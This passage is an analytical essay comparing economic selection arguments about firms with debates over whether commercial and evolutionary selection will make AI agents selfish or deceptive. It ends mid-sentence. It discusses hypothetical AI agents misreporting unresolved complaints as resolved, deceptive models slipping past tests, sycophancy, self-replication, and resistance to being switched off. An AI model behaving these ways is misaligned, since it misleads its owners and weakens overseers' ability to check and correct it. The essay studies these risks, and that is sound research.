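# How commercial selection of AI agents differs from competition among firms

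## The argument about firms and its extension to AI agents

Economists have long argued that competition shapes firms much as natural selection shapes organisms. Firms that lose money eventually close while profitable ones grow, so the surviving firms come to behave as if they were maximizing profit, even if none of their managers tried to. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have made a similar argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a company's customers. They argue that companies will keep and copy the agents that do well commercially, until the remaining agents behave as if they pursued a consistent goal, whether or not anyone meant to build them that way.

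Both arguments rely on selection, a process in which markets or people keep or copy some variants more than others because of their traits. Variants are versions that differ in some trait, such as a firm's pricing rule or an agent's instructions. In both arguments, selection leads to as-if maximization, which is behavior that looks like the pursuit of a goal whether or not anything inside the firm or agent represents that goal. The argument about firms is much older, and economists have had decades to find its weak points.

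### Survival without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that when results are uncertain, a firm cannot simply choose the action that maximizes its profit, as textbooks assume. Each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges of different actions overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, a manager cannot choose between them just by aiming to maximize profit. Alchian therefore looked at the results firms achieve instead of their plans. Firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that suffer losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their actions.

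Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can say where people will still be driving later, even though the travelers did not know. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labor even though no firm changed its methods.

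In Alchian's argument, a firm only has to beat its actual competitors to survive, and it can do that even if all of them perform poorly. Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of merit until one knows how many firms started out with it. Alchian accepted that managers plan, copy successful firms and try new things. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

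Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion. Critics had complained that real businessmen do not calculate the way economic theory supposes, and Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, answered that they do not need to. Leaves grow densest on the sunny side of a tree as if each had sought out the most light. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the equations. Firms, likewise, behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and pushed each activity to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it brought in. Selection was part of Friedman's reason for believing this. A manager may act from habit, chance "or whatnot", but if the behavior happens to match what maximization would recommend, the business gains resources and expands. If it does not match, the business loses resources, and only money from outside can keep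 it going. (Friedman put even more weight on the theory's record of predictions that nobody had managed to contradict.)

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls Alchian's version of the argument much milder than Friedman's, because it leads only to firms that are better than their rivals, while Friedman's leads to optimal ones. An AI argument based on Alchian's model would predict that the surviving agents outperform the agents they competed with. That is very different from predicting that they pursue a goal consistently.

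### What the argument assumes

Friedman's conclusion needs several conditions that he mostly left unstated. One is that firms face real competition. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) summarizes a 1951 version of the argument by the economist Stephen Enke, who restricted it to firms in active competition. He excluded isolated monopolies, which can be sloppy for a long time and still cover their costs. Some of the competitors must also maximize profit, because, as Blume and Easley note, the market can't select profit maximizers if there are none. Having many varied competitors makes it more likely that at least one has found a good way of doing business.

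The argument also requires unprofitable firms to go out of business. Blume and Easley describe two ways this could happen. An unprofitable firm that pays for its operations out of past earnings eventually uses them up, or investors stop providing capital to a firm that keeps losing it. Either mechanism can fail, for instance when a rich owner or a government covers the losses.

Selection also needs enough time. New firms take years to appear and old ones take years to fail, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* warns that an industry observed at any one moment may be far from the state that selection would eventually produce. If market conditions keep changing, most of the firms operating at a given moment may be about to fail.

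Sidney Winter, in a dissertation at Yale, found the further condition that successful behavior has to persist. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined Friedman's claim that the cause of a firm's behavior could be anything, including random chance. A firm that sets its prices at random might hit on a very good price one year, earn money and expand. The next year it draws a new price. The firm is bigger, but the good price is gone, and the expansion has spread nothing useful through the industry. Growth can favor a way of doing business only if the firm keeps doing business that way. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that his simple models of an evolving industry had shown Friedman's conclusion to be sensitive to assumptions about several issues that Friedman never mentioned.

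So something inside a firm has to last. In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) identify this lasting element as the firm's routines, meaning its settled dispositions to respond to certain cues in certain ways. Routines persist over weekends, when nobody is at work, and they can outlast the employees who carry them out, because new recruits learn the necessary habits. They also spread between firms when employees change jobs or consultants introduce them. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately.

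### From profitable firms to coherent agents

The AI version of the argument replaces profit maximization with coherence. An agent is coherent when its preferences fit together well enough that its choices maximize expected utility. In effect, it gives every possible outcome a value, weights each value by how likely an action makes that outcome, and takes the action with the highest average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates incoherence with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a little to swap the apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the fruit it began with and less money.

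Arguments of this kind do not change any machine by themselves, but Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, set out three ways the losses they describe could do so. The agent might notice that its preferences conflict and reform them. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, might favor coherence. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Commercial selection covers the second and third routes, since companies choose which agents to build, buy and keep, and companies that choose badly may lose business to others. It does not cover the first, because an agent could reform its own preferences without a market.

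One of Grace's examples is a shopping assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than the original membership, for morning classes they can't attend. Grace observes that the assistant's makers and users have a reason to fix this if they like money and can alter the assistant. They can see the loss on the bill without knowing any theorem about rational choice.

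Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had objected that coherence rules nothing out because any behavior maximizes some utility function. In his view, a creature that twitches on the ground may value exactly that series of twitches. Grace answered that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out, and that a creature with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even if an onlooker could interpret its twitching as what it values. Reform would tend to leave the creature pursuing roughly the same aims with less waste, and so make it more goal-directed. Grace offered this as a guess, and it is plausible. The strength of the pressure is unknown, and Grace pointed out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. The detailed argument also deals almost entirely with self-reform. Grace expected the other two routes,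 which are the ones a market would supply, to work similarly but had not thought them through.

Commercial selection may not shape AI agents the way competition shapes firms, because buyers select agents according to the buyers' own preferences. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI could be perfectly coherent and simply value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner would still have every reason to alter or replace it. AI Impacts argues more generally that people with power over an agent want its preferences to match their own, and that it is unclear that they have any further reason to want it to be coherent. A buyer would therefore drop a coherent agent with the wrong goal as readily as an incoherent one, provided the buyer could see what the agent was costing them. That is a demanding condition,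 and some writers expect much worse from the same competition. Hendrycks (2023), for example, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will favor selfish agents.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online shoe shop wants software to answer customers who ask about late parcels and returns. The shop buys access to a model rather than training its own. A model is a trained neural network with fixed weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network responds. The company that trained the model is the developer. It also sells access to thousands of other businesses, and it decides when to release, change or withdraw the model. The shop adds instructions, such as a rule that refunds under $50 need no human approval. It also adds tools for using the order database and the payment system, and a memory in which the software keeps notes on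 earlier conversations. The model together with these instructions, tools and memory is the deployed agent. The shop, which uses the agent in its own business, is the deploying firm.

Suppose the agent gives refunds too freely. The shop could rewrite one line of the instructions, which would change the agent but not the model. It could also move the same instructions to another developer's model. The developer could retire the model, and then every shop that built an agent on it would have to switch to another model, however well its agent was doing. Or the shop could fail to notice the problem, lose money and close, which would end the agent while other businesses kept using the model.

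Changes like these amount to evolution by natural selection if three conditions hold, which the biologist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin's theory in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in the population must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differing fitness), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). For AI agents, a variant's fitness is its share of future use or of the agents that come after it, and heredity is the tendency of those later agents to resemble what they were copied or built from. Hodgson and Knudsen add that selection can work either by keeping some members of an existing set or by producing successors. A shop selects in the first way when it switches off one of its two agents, and in the second when it copies a rival's instructions.

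A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. Say that a tenth of all shoe shops give their agents a strict refund rule and the rest a generous one. The simplest model of selection, which Godfrey-Smith sets out in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, gives the strict rule's share after one round of copying as

p′ = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

where p is its share now, and A and B are the average numbers of copies that the strict and generous versions leave. If the strict version leaves 1.2 copies for every one that the generous version leaves, its share goes from 10% to just under 12% in one round and reaches about half after twelve. Twelve rounds would take twelve years if shops reconsidered their agents annually, and three months if they did so every week.

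This model assumes perfect copying. If every shop that adopted the strict rule also softened it a little, the rule might never spread, however profitable it was. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about organisms, noting that a population need not change when a useful trait arises but offspring do not inherit it. The same applies to Winter's firm with its random prices. AI agents seem better suited to selection than firms, since anyone with access can copy weights and written instructions exactly, whereas a firm's routine has to pass through people's habits. But an agent with exactly the same instructions may behave differently once the developer changes the underlying model.

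Godfrey-Smith also notes that nothing in the three conditions requires new variants to arise at random, and nothing in them says who or what does the removing. Competition among AI agents could meet all three and still differ from competition among firms on five points:

1. Thousands of deployed agents can run on one model, so a crowded market may contain far fewer independent competitors than it seems to.
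2. Alchian's travelers chose their roads blindly, while the people who write an agent's instructions or train its successor usually expect the new version to do better.
3. A firm closes when its money runs out, whatever its managers would like, but an agent usually disappears because a deploying firm or a developer decided to replace it.
4. Firms can take years to fail, and a shop can replace its agent in an afternoon.
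5. In the tradition of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, according to *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024), the firm both carries the lasting differences in ability and undergoes the selection, whereas with AI the lasting differences may lie in the model, the agent's instructions or the firm that uses them.

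## Arguments over whether human choice of AI systems works like natural selection

People usually decide which AI agents to replace, whereas firms close when they run out of money. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this difference is unimportant and expects competition to produce selfish, power-seeking agents even though people choose them. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that the difference matters a great deal, because animals that people breed turn out very different from those that choose their own mates.

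### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both claims are true, the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build agents that are not.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because AI will meet the three conditions that Lewontin drew from Darwin. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI and will adapt it to their own tasks. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. Developers provide it when they copy and modify a system, and even when they train a new one from scratch, since they reuse designs and training data that worked before. Fitness will differ because people copy some agents more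 than others. Accuracy and efficiency help an agent spread, but Hendrycks thinks less welcome traits could help too. An agent that merely appears useful may sell well. A company will hesitate to switch off an agent it has built into its daily operations. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, as one of Hendrycks's own examples shows. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and turned to another browser, built on the same technology as Chrome, from its rival Google. So browsers varied, resembled their predecessors and spread at different rates, as the conditions require. But people made every decision, and they ended up with better browsers, so meeting the conditions can't by itself show that AI will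 turn out badly.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copying is perfectly faithful, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the value of the trait in each individual, w is the number of copies that the individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose there are four agents, two that are easy to switch off (z = 0) and two that are hard to switch off (z = 1). If the hard ones leave two copies each and the easy ones leave one, the average rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If buyers avoid agents that they can't switch off, and the numbers of copies are reversed, the average falls to about 0.33. The equation is equally true in both cases. To know which way AI agents will go, one has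 to know who is making the copies and what they are looking for.

Hendrycks fills this gap partly with examples from biology and partly with a story about markets. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. In the market story, companies check their agents less as months pass without a need for correction, and give them increasingly open-ended tasks. Some companies also set weaker rules. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes succeed where the other fails, and competitors will have to copy it or fall behind. Eventually AI agents design their own successors, and people lose their influence over what the next generation is like.

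Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to mean behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has selfish intentions. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. But employers buy automation on purpose, and the AI need not resist their control. Evidence that markets favor agents that are selfish in this sense would therefore give little reason to think that markets favor agents that deceive their owners. For that conclusion, Hendrycks relies on the further claim that deception and power help an agent spread, and whether they do depends largely on what the people choosing agents can see.

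In artificial selection, people choose which individuals reproduce. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Lewontin's conditions hold whether a drought kills the weaker plants or a farmer pulls them up. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the biology but disagree about what it allows him to predict.

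### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich note that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them while being more or less Darwinian. They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations on several scales. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on accident, and how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits. Populations that score high on most scales are typical cases of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case because some grow more than others but they do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they reproduce but do not mutate.

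AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several respects. Developers borrow from each other's systems, which mixes the lines of descent, and they can replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the involvement of intelligent agents. People can direct variation by making new versions that they expect to do better, and they can direct selection by deciding which versions to keep. Plant breeders who use radiation to cause random mutations direct only selection, by deciding which plants to grow on. With firms, the situation is roughly reversed, because managers plan, as Alchian accepted, but don't decide which plans the market will reward.

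Boudry and Friederich argued that directed selection matters more than directed variation, and they based their comparison with domestication on it. A population is domesticated when people control which of its members reproduce. Animals that escape and reproduce outside human control go feral. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because the overwhelming majority choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich wrote that AI systems were still fully domesticated. Developers decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not make slightly different copies of itself that competed to become GPT-5. Developers kept this control even when they used genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by repeated variation and selection.

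They then accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He argues that it will apply to AI using Lewontin's broad definition, which includes a farmer choosing seed, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Selection in the broad sense need not produce selfishness. Dogs, for example, meet all of Lewontin's conditions, because they vary, their traits are heritable, and some leave more offspring than others. But breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

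This is a good objection to the examples of lions and cuckoos, but it is less effective against the story about markets, in which people pick the agents with weaker rules because those agents earn more. Boudry and Friederich would classify these people as breeders, and they say clearly that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. Domestication is therefore much less reassuring than it first appears. To predict which traits will spread, we need to know what the people controlling reproduction want and how well they can detect it.

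Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people select AI systems and hides its selfishness so that they will choose it. They reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it does not rule out training that produces some selfishness by accident and poor tests that fail to catch it. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause other catastrophes, but leave these out because they would not be cases of natural selection. They also leave out the argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so an advanced agent might acquire it without evolving.

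### What aviation and nuclear power show

Even if every buyer chooses carefully, a market can produce results that no participant intended. Boudry and Friederich look at aviation and nuclear power to see whether competition makes dangerous technologies more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who wanted safe flights, and airlines that neglected safety risked their reputations. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In nuclear power, the estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell over the decades, although some early critics had expected a race to build cheap reactors to weaken safety standards. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it generates.

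These examples refute the idea that competition always erodes safety. They don't show that competition caused the improvement, and Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation, liability law and better engineering. Nuclear power is a particularly weak example of buyers selecting for safety, because few people choose their electricity by comparing reactors. Much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from regulation, which some analysts cited by Boudry and Friederich consider excessive. Air travel is closer to a consumer market, but plane crashes are hard to hide, whereas a shop that uses an AI agent may not notice its mistakes.

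Hendrycks draws the opposite lesson from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed much better, but their makers understood them less well. Competition did weaken a safety property here, but becoming harder to understand is not the same as becoming more selfish. Developers chose these systems for their performance, and it is doubtful that anyone wanted the opacity that came with it.

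Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. A nuclear regulator can list specific failures, such as a loss of coolant, and work out how each might happen. General-purpose AI could contribute to harms ranging from a biological attack to a dangerous concentration of political power, and nobody can list them all in advance. Boudry and Friederich respond that a technology with many uses will also face many tests and rules, and that these put human pressure on its development. However, more tests help only against the problems they measure.

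Boudry and Friederich also concede that engineers understand an aircraft far better than they understand a neural network. But they point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and that this did not make their choices blind. It did sometimes lead to unpleasant results, as when potato varieties that growers had chosen for food became poisonous.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the control of clever machines

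In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026, the virus biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry reopened the question. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domestication and going feral. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, although no human selected for them.

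In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quoted and answered the objections that Müller and two colleagues had raised against his work with Friederich, and he later published a short version in PNAS. In the most interesting objection, as he quotes it, they argue that farmers selected animals and crops for traits that don't affect how easily people can control them, such as fur color or the size of a corn stalk. People will select evolvable AI for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans control other species, so breeding AI successfully would gradually weaken people's control over it.

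In evolutionary terms, this is a claim about correlated traits, where selecting for one also changes the other. Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster, yet they are as easy to control as ever.

Neither example settles much. Breeders have selected for temperament as well as appearance, as Boudry and Friederich's obedient dogs show, so the contrast with animals is less sharp than Müller and colleagues make it. Chess programs are a poor stand-in for commercial agents. Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is or how its makers trained it, and that developers would have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their situation. Whether more capable systems of that kind are harder to control is an empirical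 question. If they are, a shop that always buys the most capable agent will unintentionally buy agents that are harder to control.

Müller and colleagues also objected that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which anyone can then copy and change. Müller and colleagues think the process resembles ecology more than farming because so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control, since thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without coordination and often without any plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

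He is right that adding more people does not make selection blind. The point about different tastes depends on buyers having them. Some dog owners want a guard and others want a companion, but most shops that buy a customer-service agent want to reduce costs, and a thousand breeders with the same preference may select as strongly in one direction as a single breeder would. Dispersed control also makes the remedy difficult. In announcing the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said the paper recommends centralized, absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction. Independent breeders cannot provide centralized control, even if each of them chooses deliberately.

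### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides applied their categories to a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. The program is designed to improve coding agents and keeps an archive of those it has produced. It picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests it on programming tasks to see whether it has gained a viable and interesting ability. The agents work on their own code, so an agent that programs better may also be better at producing the next version.

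In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues count the Darwin Gödel Machine among techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. They think it matters that the process improves the system's own coding ability as well as its test scores. The tests are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. None of the machine's agents reproduces in the wild. Boudry considers the machine an instance of breeding because humans chose both tests, and an agent's scores largely determine whether it produces offspring.

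The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. AI now designs the new variants, while people still define success. Boudry has the better case on whether selection is blind, at least if directed selection is what counts. But people do less here than a dog breeder, who looks at each litter and may reject a puppy for a reason that nobody wrote down beforehand. In an automated loop, an agent that scores well can become a parent before anyone has noticed what else is different about it. If an agent scored well on SWE-bench in a way that was useless to working programmers, the loop could still select it, even though people had set the criterion and didn't want that result.

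### Deliberate choice with unwanted results

Much of the dispute conflates two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that selection is not blind, because people with expectations and preferences decide which AI systems continue. The second is that these systems have the traits those people wanted. Boudry and his critics mostly argue about the first claim, and his argument is stronger than theirs for AI under human control. However, his own examples make the second claim look doubtful.

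Müller and colleagues warned that developers might select for docility while platforms using their systems select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts this and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as appealing and addictive as they could. He attributes the harm to the pursuit of profit, not to blind evolution. That seems correct, but it also means a product can be thoroughly domesticated and still greatly harm its buyers, since tobacco companies were selecting for sales and smokers were not choosing to become ill.

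The two sides nearly agree about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Hendrycks predicts it because people reward answers that match their own beliefs, including false ones. Boudry lists it among the results of domestication. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and gives it no desire to dominate. The danger, it argues, is that chatbots confirm unhealthy beliefs, and it cites cases in which users became paranoid or psychotic or killed themselves after such encouragement. A trait can therefore spread because users like it, even if it harms some of them. This requires no selfish drive, so showing that AI lacks one does not rule out the danger.

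Competition among the firms choosing the agents can widen the gap. Suppose one shoe shop forbids its agent to mislead customers about refunds. A second shop only tells its agent to keep refunds down, and the agent's vague answers lead some customers to give up. If the second shop earns more and expands, or the first copies it to keep up, misleading agents become more common, even though both owners chose deliberately and the first dislikes the outcome. The market selects among shops, much as Alchian described, and the shops pass the pressure on to their agents. This seems to me the most plausible route to Hendrycks's conclusion, and the distinction between breeding and blind selection doesn't rule it out. It needs the same conditions as Friedman's argument. Honest refunds must cost a shop enough to make it close or change its policy before angry customers or regulators make dishonesty more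 expensive.

Breeders can also fail to notice a trait they would have rejected. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that tests of increasingly complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning they examine outward behavior and not the mechanism behind it. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails badly in a share p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails in 0.3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million conversations with customers.

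Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that testing will probably be phenotypic, meaning based on outward traits, and that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also worked this way until very recently. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a flaw that a developer misses in a model may be present in every agent that runs on it, whereas a flaw that a breeder misses in one puppy is limited to that dog until it has offspring.

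Boudry also denies that a language model can really deceive, since it has nothing to gain. Deceptive markings on a moth's wings evolved through a feedback loop in which the genes of successful deceivers became more common. He writes that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to accept in a commercial market. If a shop keeps whichever agent reports the most resolved complaints, an agent that reports unresolved complaints as resolved is more likely to stay in use and to serve as the pattern for its successor. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, just as the moth doesn't. Boudry has a better answer in his earlier essay, though it covers only the deception that developers find. He says they retrain their models when they find deceptive behavior, so deception lowers fitness.

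Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 10 of which are deceptive, and discards every model that fails a test. If the test catches 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly rejects none of the honest ones, 90 honest models and two deceptive ones remain. Selection has reduced the deceptive share from 10% to about 2%, but this test could not catch the two that remain, and running it on their copies would achieve little. Müller and colleagues made a similar point about containment, comparing it to antibiotics that kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison for AI that has escaped human control. It also applies to AI under human control when the tests stay the same and deceptive variants keep appearing.

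### Reproduction outside human control

All the participants agree that AI systems reproducing and competing without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, expect that such systems would come to resist people who tried to switch them off. The participants disagree about how near that situation is. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they acknowledge that this did not result from evolution. Boudry replies that today's systems have always been domesticated. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or through malice.

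Boudry does not expect feral AI to end the world. He expects docile AI to help hunt it down, in a struggle like the one between hackers and antivirus makers, which has gone on for decades without a permanent winner. But most computer viruses do not mutate, which is why he and Friederich had classed them as marginal cases of evolution. He notes that some viruses do alter their own code, but decades of containing the others are weak evidence that people could contain replicators that would vary with every generation and might be able to plan.

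Boudry and Friederich also offer a reassurance that conflicts with their own framework. They argue that AI systems intelligent enough to improve themselves would direct their own evolution, so even AI beyond human control might not undergo blind selection. That could be true of a single system that decided everything about its successors. But if many such systems competed for computing power, each could design its successors with great foresight and none would control which lines of descent survived. Selection would still be undirected even though variation was directed. Similarly, firms can fail even when their managers plan carefully.

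Domestication comes in degrees, as Boudry and Friederich say, and this makes it hard to know when a system has started to leave it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a later letter to PNAS, proposed checking for five properties:

- the system can start new copies of itself;
- its instructions, memories or tools persist in later versions;
- it has some way to vary, such as rewriting its own instructions;
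- something selects among the versions, which could be a benchmark, a market or the need to evade removal;
- it has access to outside resources such as web browsers or cloud computers.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each agent's ancestry. The shoe shop's agent already has several of these properties. It keeps notes from earlier conversations, it can reach the payment system, and the shop will replace it if it does badly. If the shop also let it revise its own instructions and start extra copies of itself during the holiday rush, it would have all five, although the shop would still pay for every copy and could switch them off.

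## Economic models of which firms and which machines a market keeps

The dispute over breeding and blind selection mostly leaves out prices. A shop that buys a wasteful agent pays for the waste, and economists would expect this cost to push buyers toward better agents without oversight. Two formal models test this expectation, one of firms that grow or shrink with their profits and one of machines that copy themselves inside profit-maximizing firms.

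### Firms that grow out of their own profits

Friedman's argument combines a claim about which firms survive with a claim about how an economy of survivors behaves. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, examined the two separately. In their model, workers supply the same inputs every period. Each firm has one owner and a fixed rule for deciding what to make, given prices and a budget. Production takes a period, so a firm has to pay for its inputs before it has anything to sell. It can't borrow, and only its owner can invest in it. The owner spends part of each period's revenue on consumption and reinvests the rest, which becomes the firm's budget for the next period.

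Suppose one firm earns $1.20 for every dollar it spends on inputs, another earns $1.15, and both owners reinvest 90% of their revenue. Each dollar of capital becomes $1.08 in the first firm and about $1.04 in the second. If both firms started with the same capital and these returns lasted, the first would have about eight times as much capital as the second after 50 periods. The second firm would never make a loss, but its share of the market would keep shrinking.

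Blume and Easley prove a general version of this. If two owners are equally patient and their firms use the same technology, a firm that maximizes profit eventually drives out one that keeps doing noticeably worse. Equal patience matters because if the owner of the better firm in the example reinvested only 85% of revenue, each dollar would become $1.02, and that firm would dwindle instead. Enke's exception for monopolies holds in this model too, because the price of a good rises as its only producer's output falls.

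### Profit maximizers in an inefficient economy

In the standard equilibrium of economic theory, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Blume and Easley found that selection may never lead to this equilibrium, even if every firm maximizes profit.

In the simplest example, one firm makes mostly good x and the other mostly good y. Customers want the two in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right gloves. If the first firm has too much capital, it produces so much x that the price collapses, and the firm loses much of its capital. The second firm then has too much capital and floods the market with y. These swings die away if customers are willing enough to substitute one good for the other. They continue forever if a 10% change in the relative price changes the relative amounts people buy by less than about 4%. If customers substitute even less, the swings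 become chaotic.

Another example has four firms, which make the following amounts from one unit of input:

| Firm | Good x | Good y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. Splitting a unit of input between firms 1 and 2 can yield as much x as firm 4 makes, and about 0.76 of y compared with firm 4's 0.70. But if customers are inflexible enough, only firms 3 and 4 survive.

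An extreme case helps to explain why. Suppose only x has value in one period and only y in the next. Capital compounds, so a firm's growth over the two periods depends on the product of its two outputs. The product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for firm 1 and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 for firm 3. Firm 1 gains a lead in the good period but loses more than that lead in the bad one. If firms 1 and 2 merged and divided their capital sensibly, they would drive out the other two. Without a merger, Blume and Easley simulated a newcomer with firm 1's technology entering a market that firms 3 and 4 already occupied, and it failed even with a third of all the capital.

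Outside investment does not necessarily solve the problem, even though investors can move money to the best firms. If all investors predict returns correctly, inefficient firms never receive any money, so selection has none to remove. If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on whether its backers keep their wealth. In one example, an investor who always expects the equilibrium prices competes with one who always puts an eighth of their money into an inefficient firm. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94% of it. This result depends on a particular rule for how the first investor divides money between firms, but it shows that outside funds can keep an unprofitable firm alive indefinitely.

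### Machines that make machines

The firms in Blume and Easley's model decide what they produce. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what happens when software makes part of this decision. Their economy has hardware and a fixed supply of electricity, which together produce output that can become either consumption goods or new hardware. A machine is one unit of hardware running a program with a parameter h. It turns its first h units of output into copies of itself, including the program, and the rest into consumption goods. A firm buys a machine, decides how much electricity to give it and sells what it makes, but can't change h. If the machine produces f(e) units of output from an amount e of electricity, the firm gets

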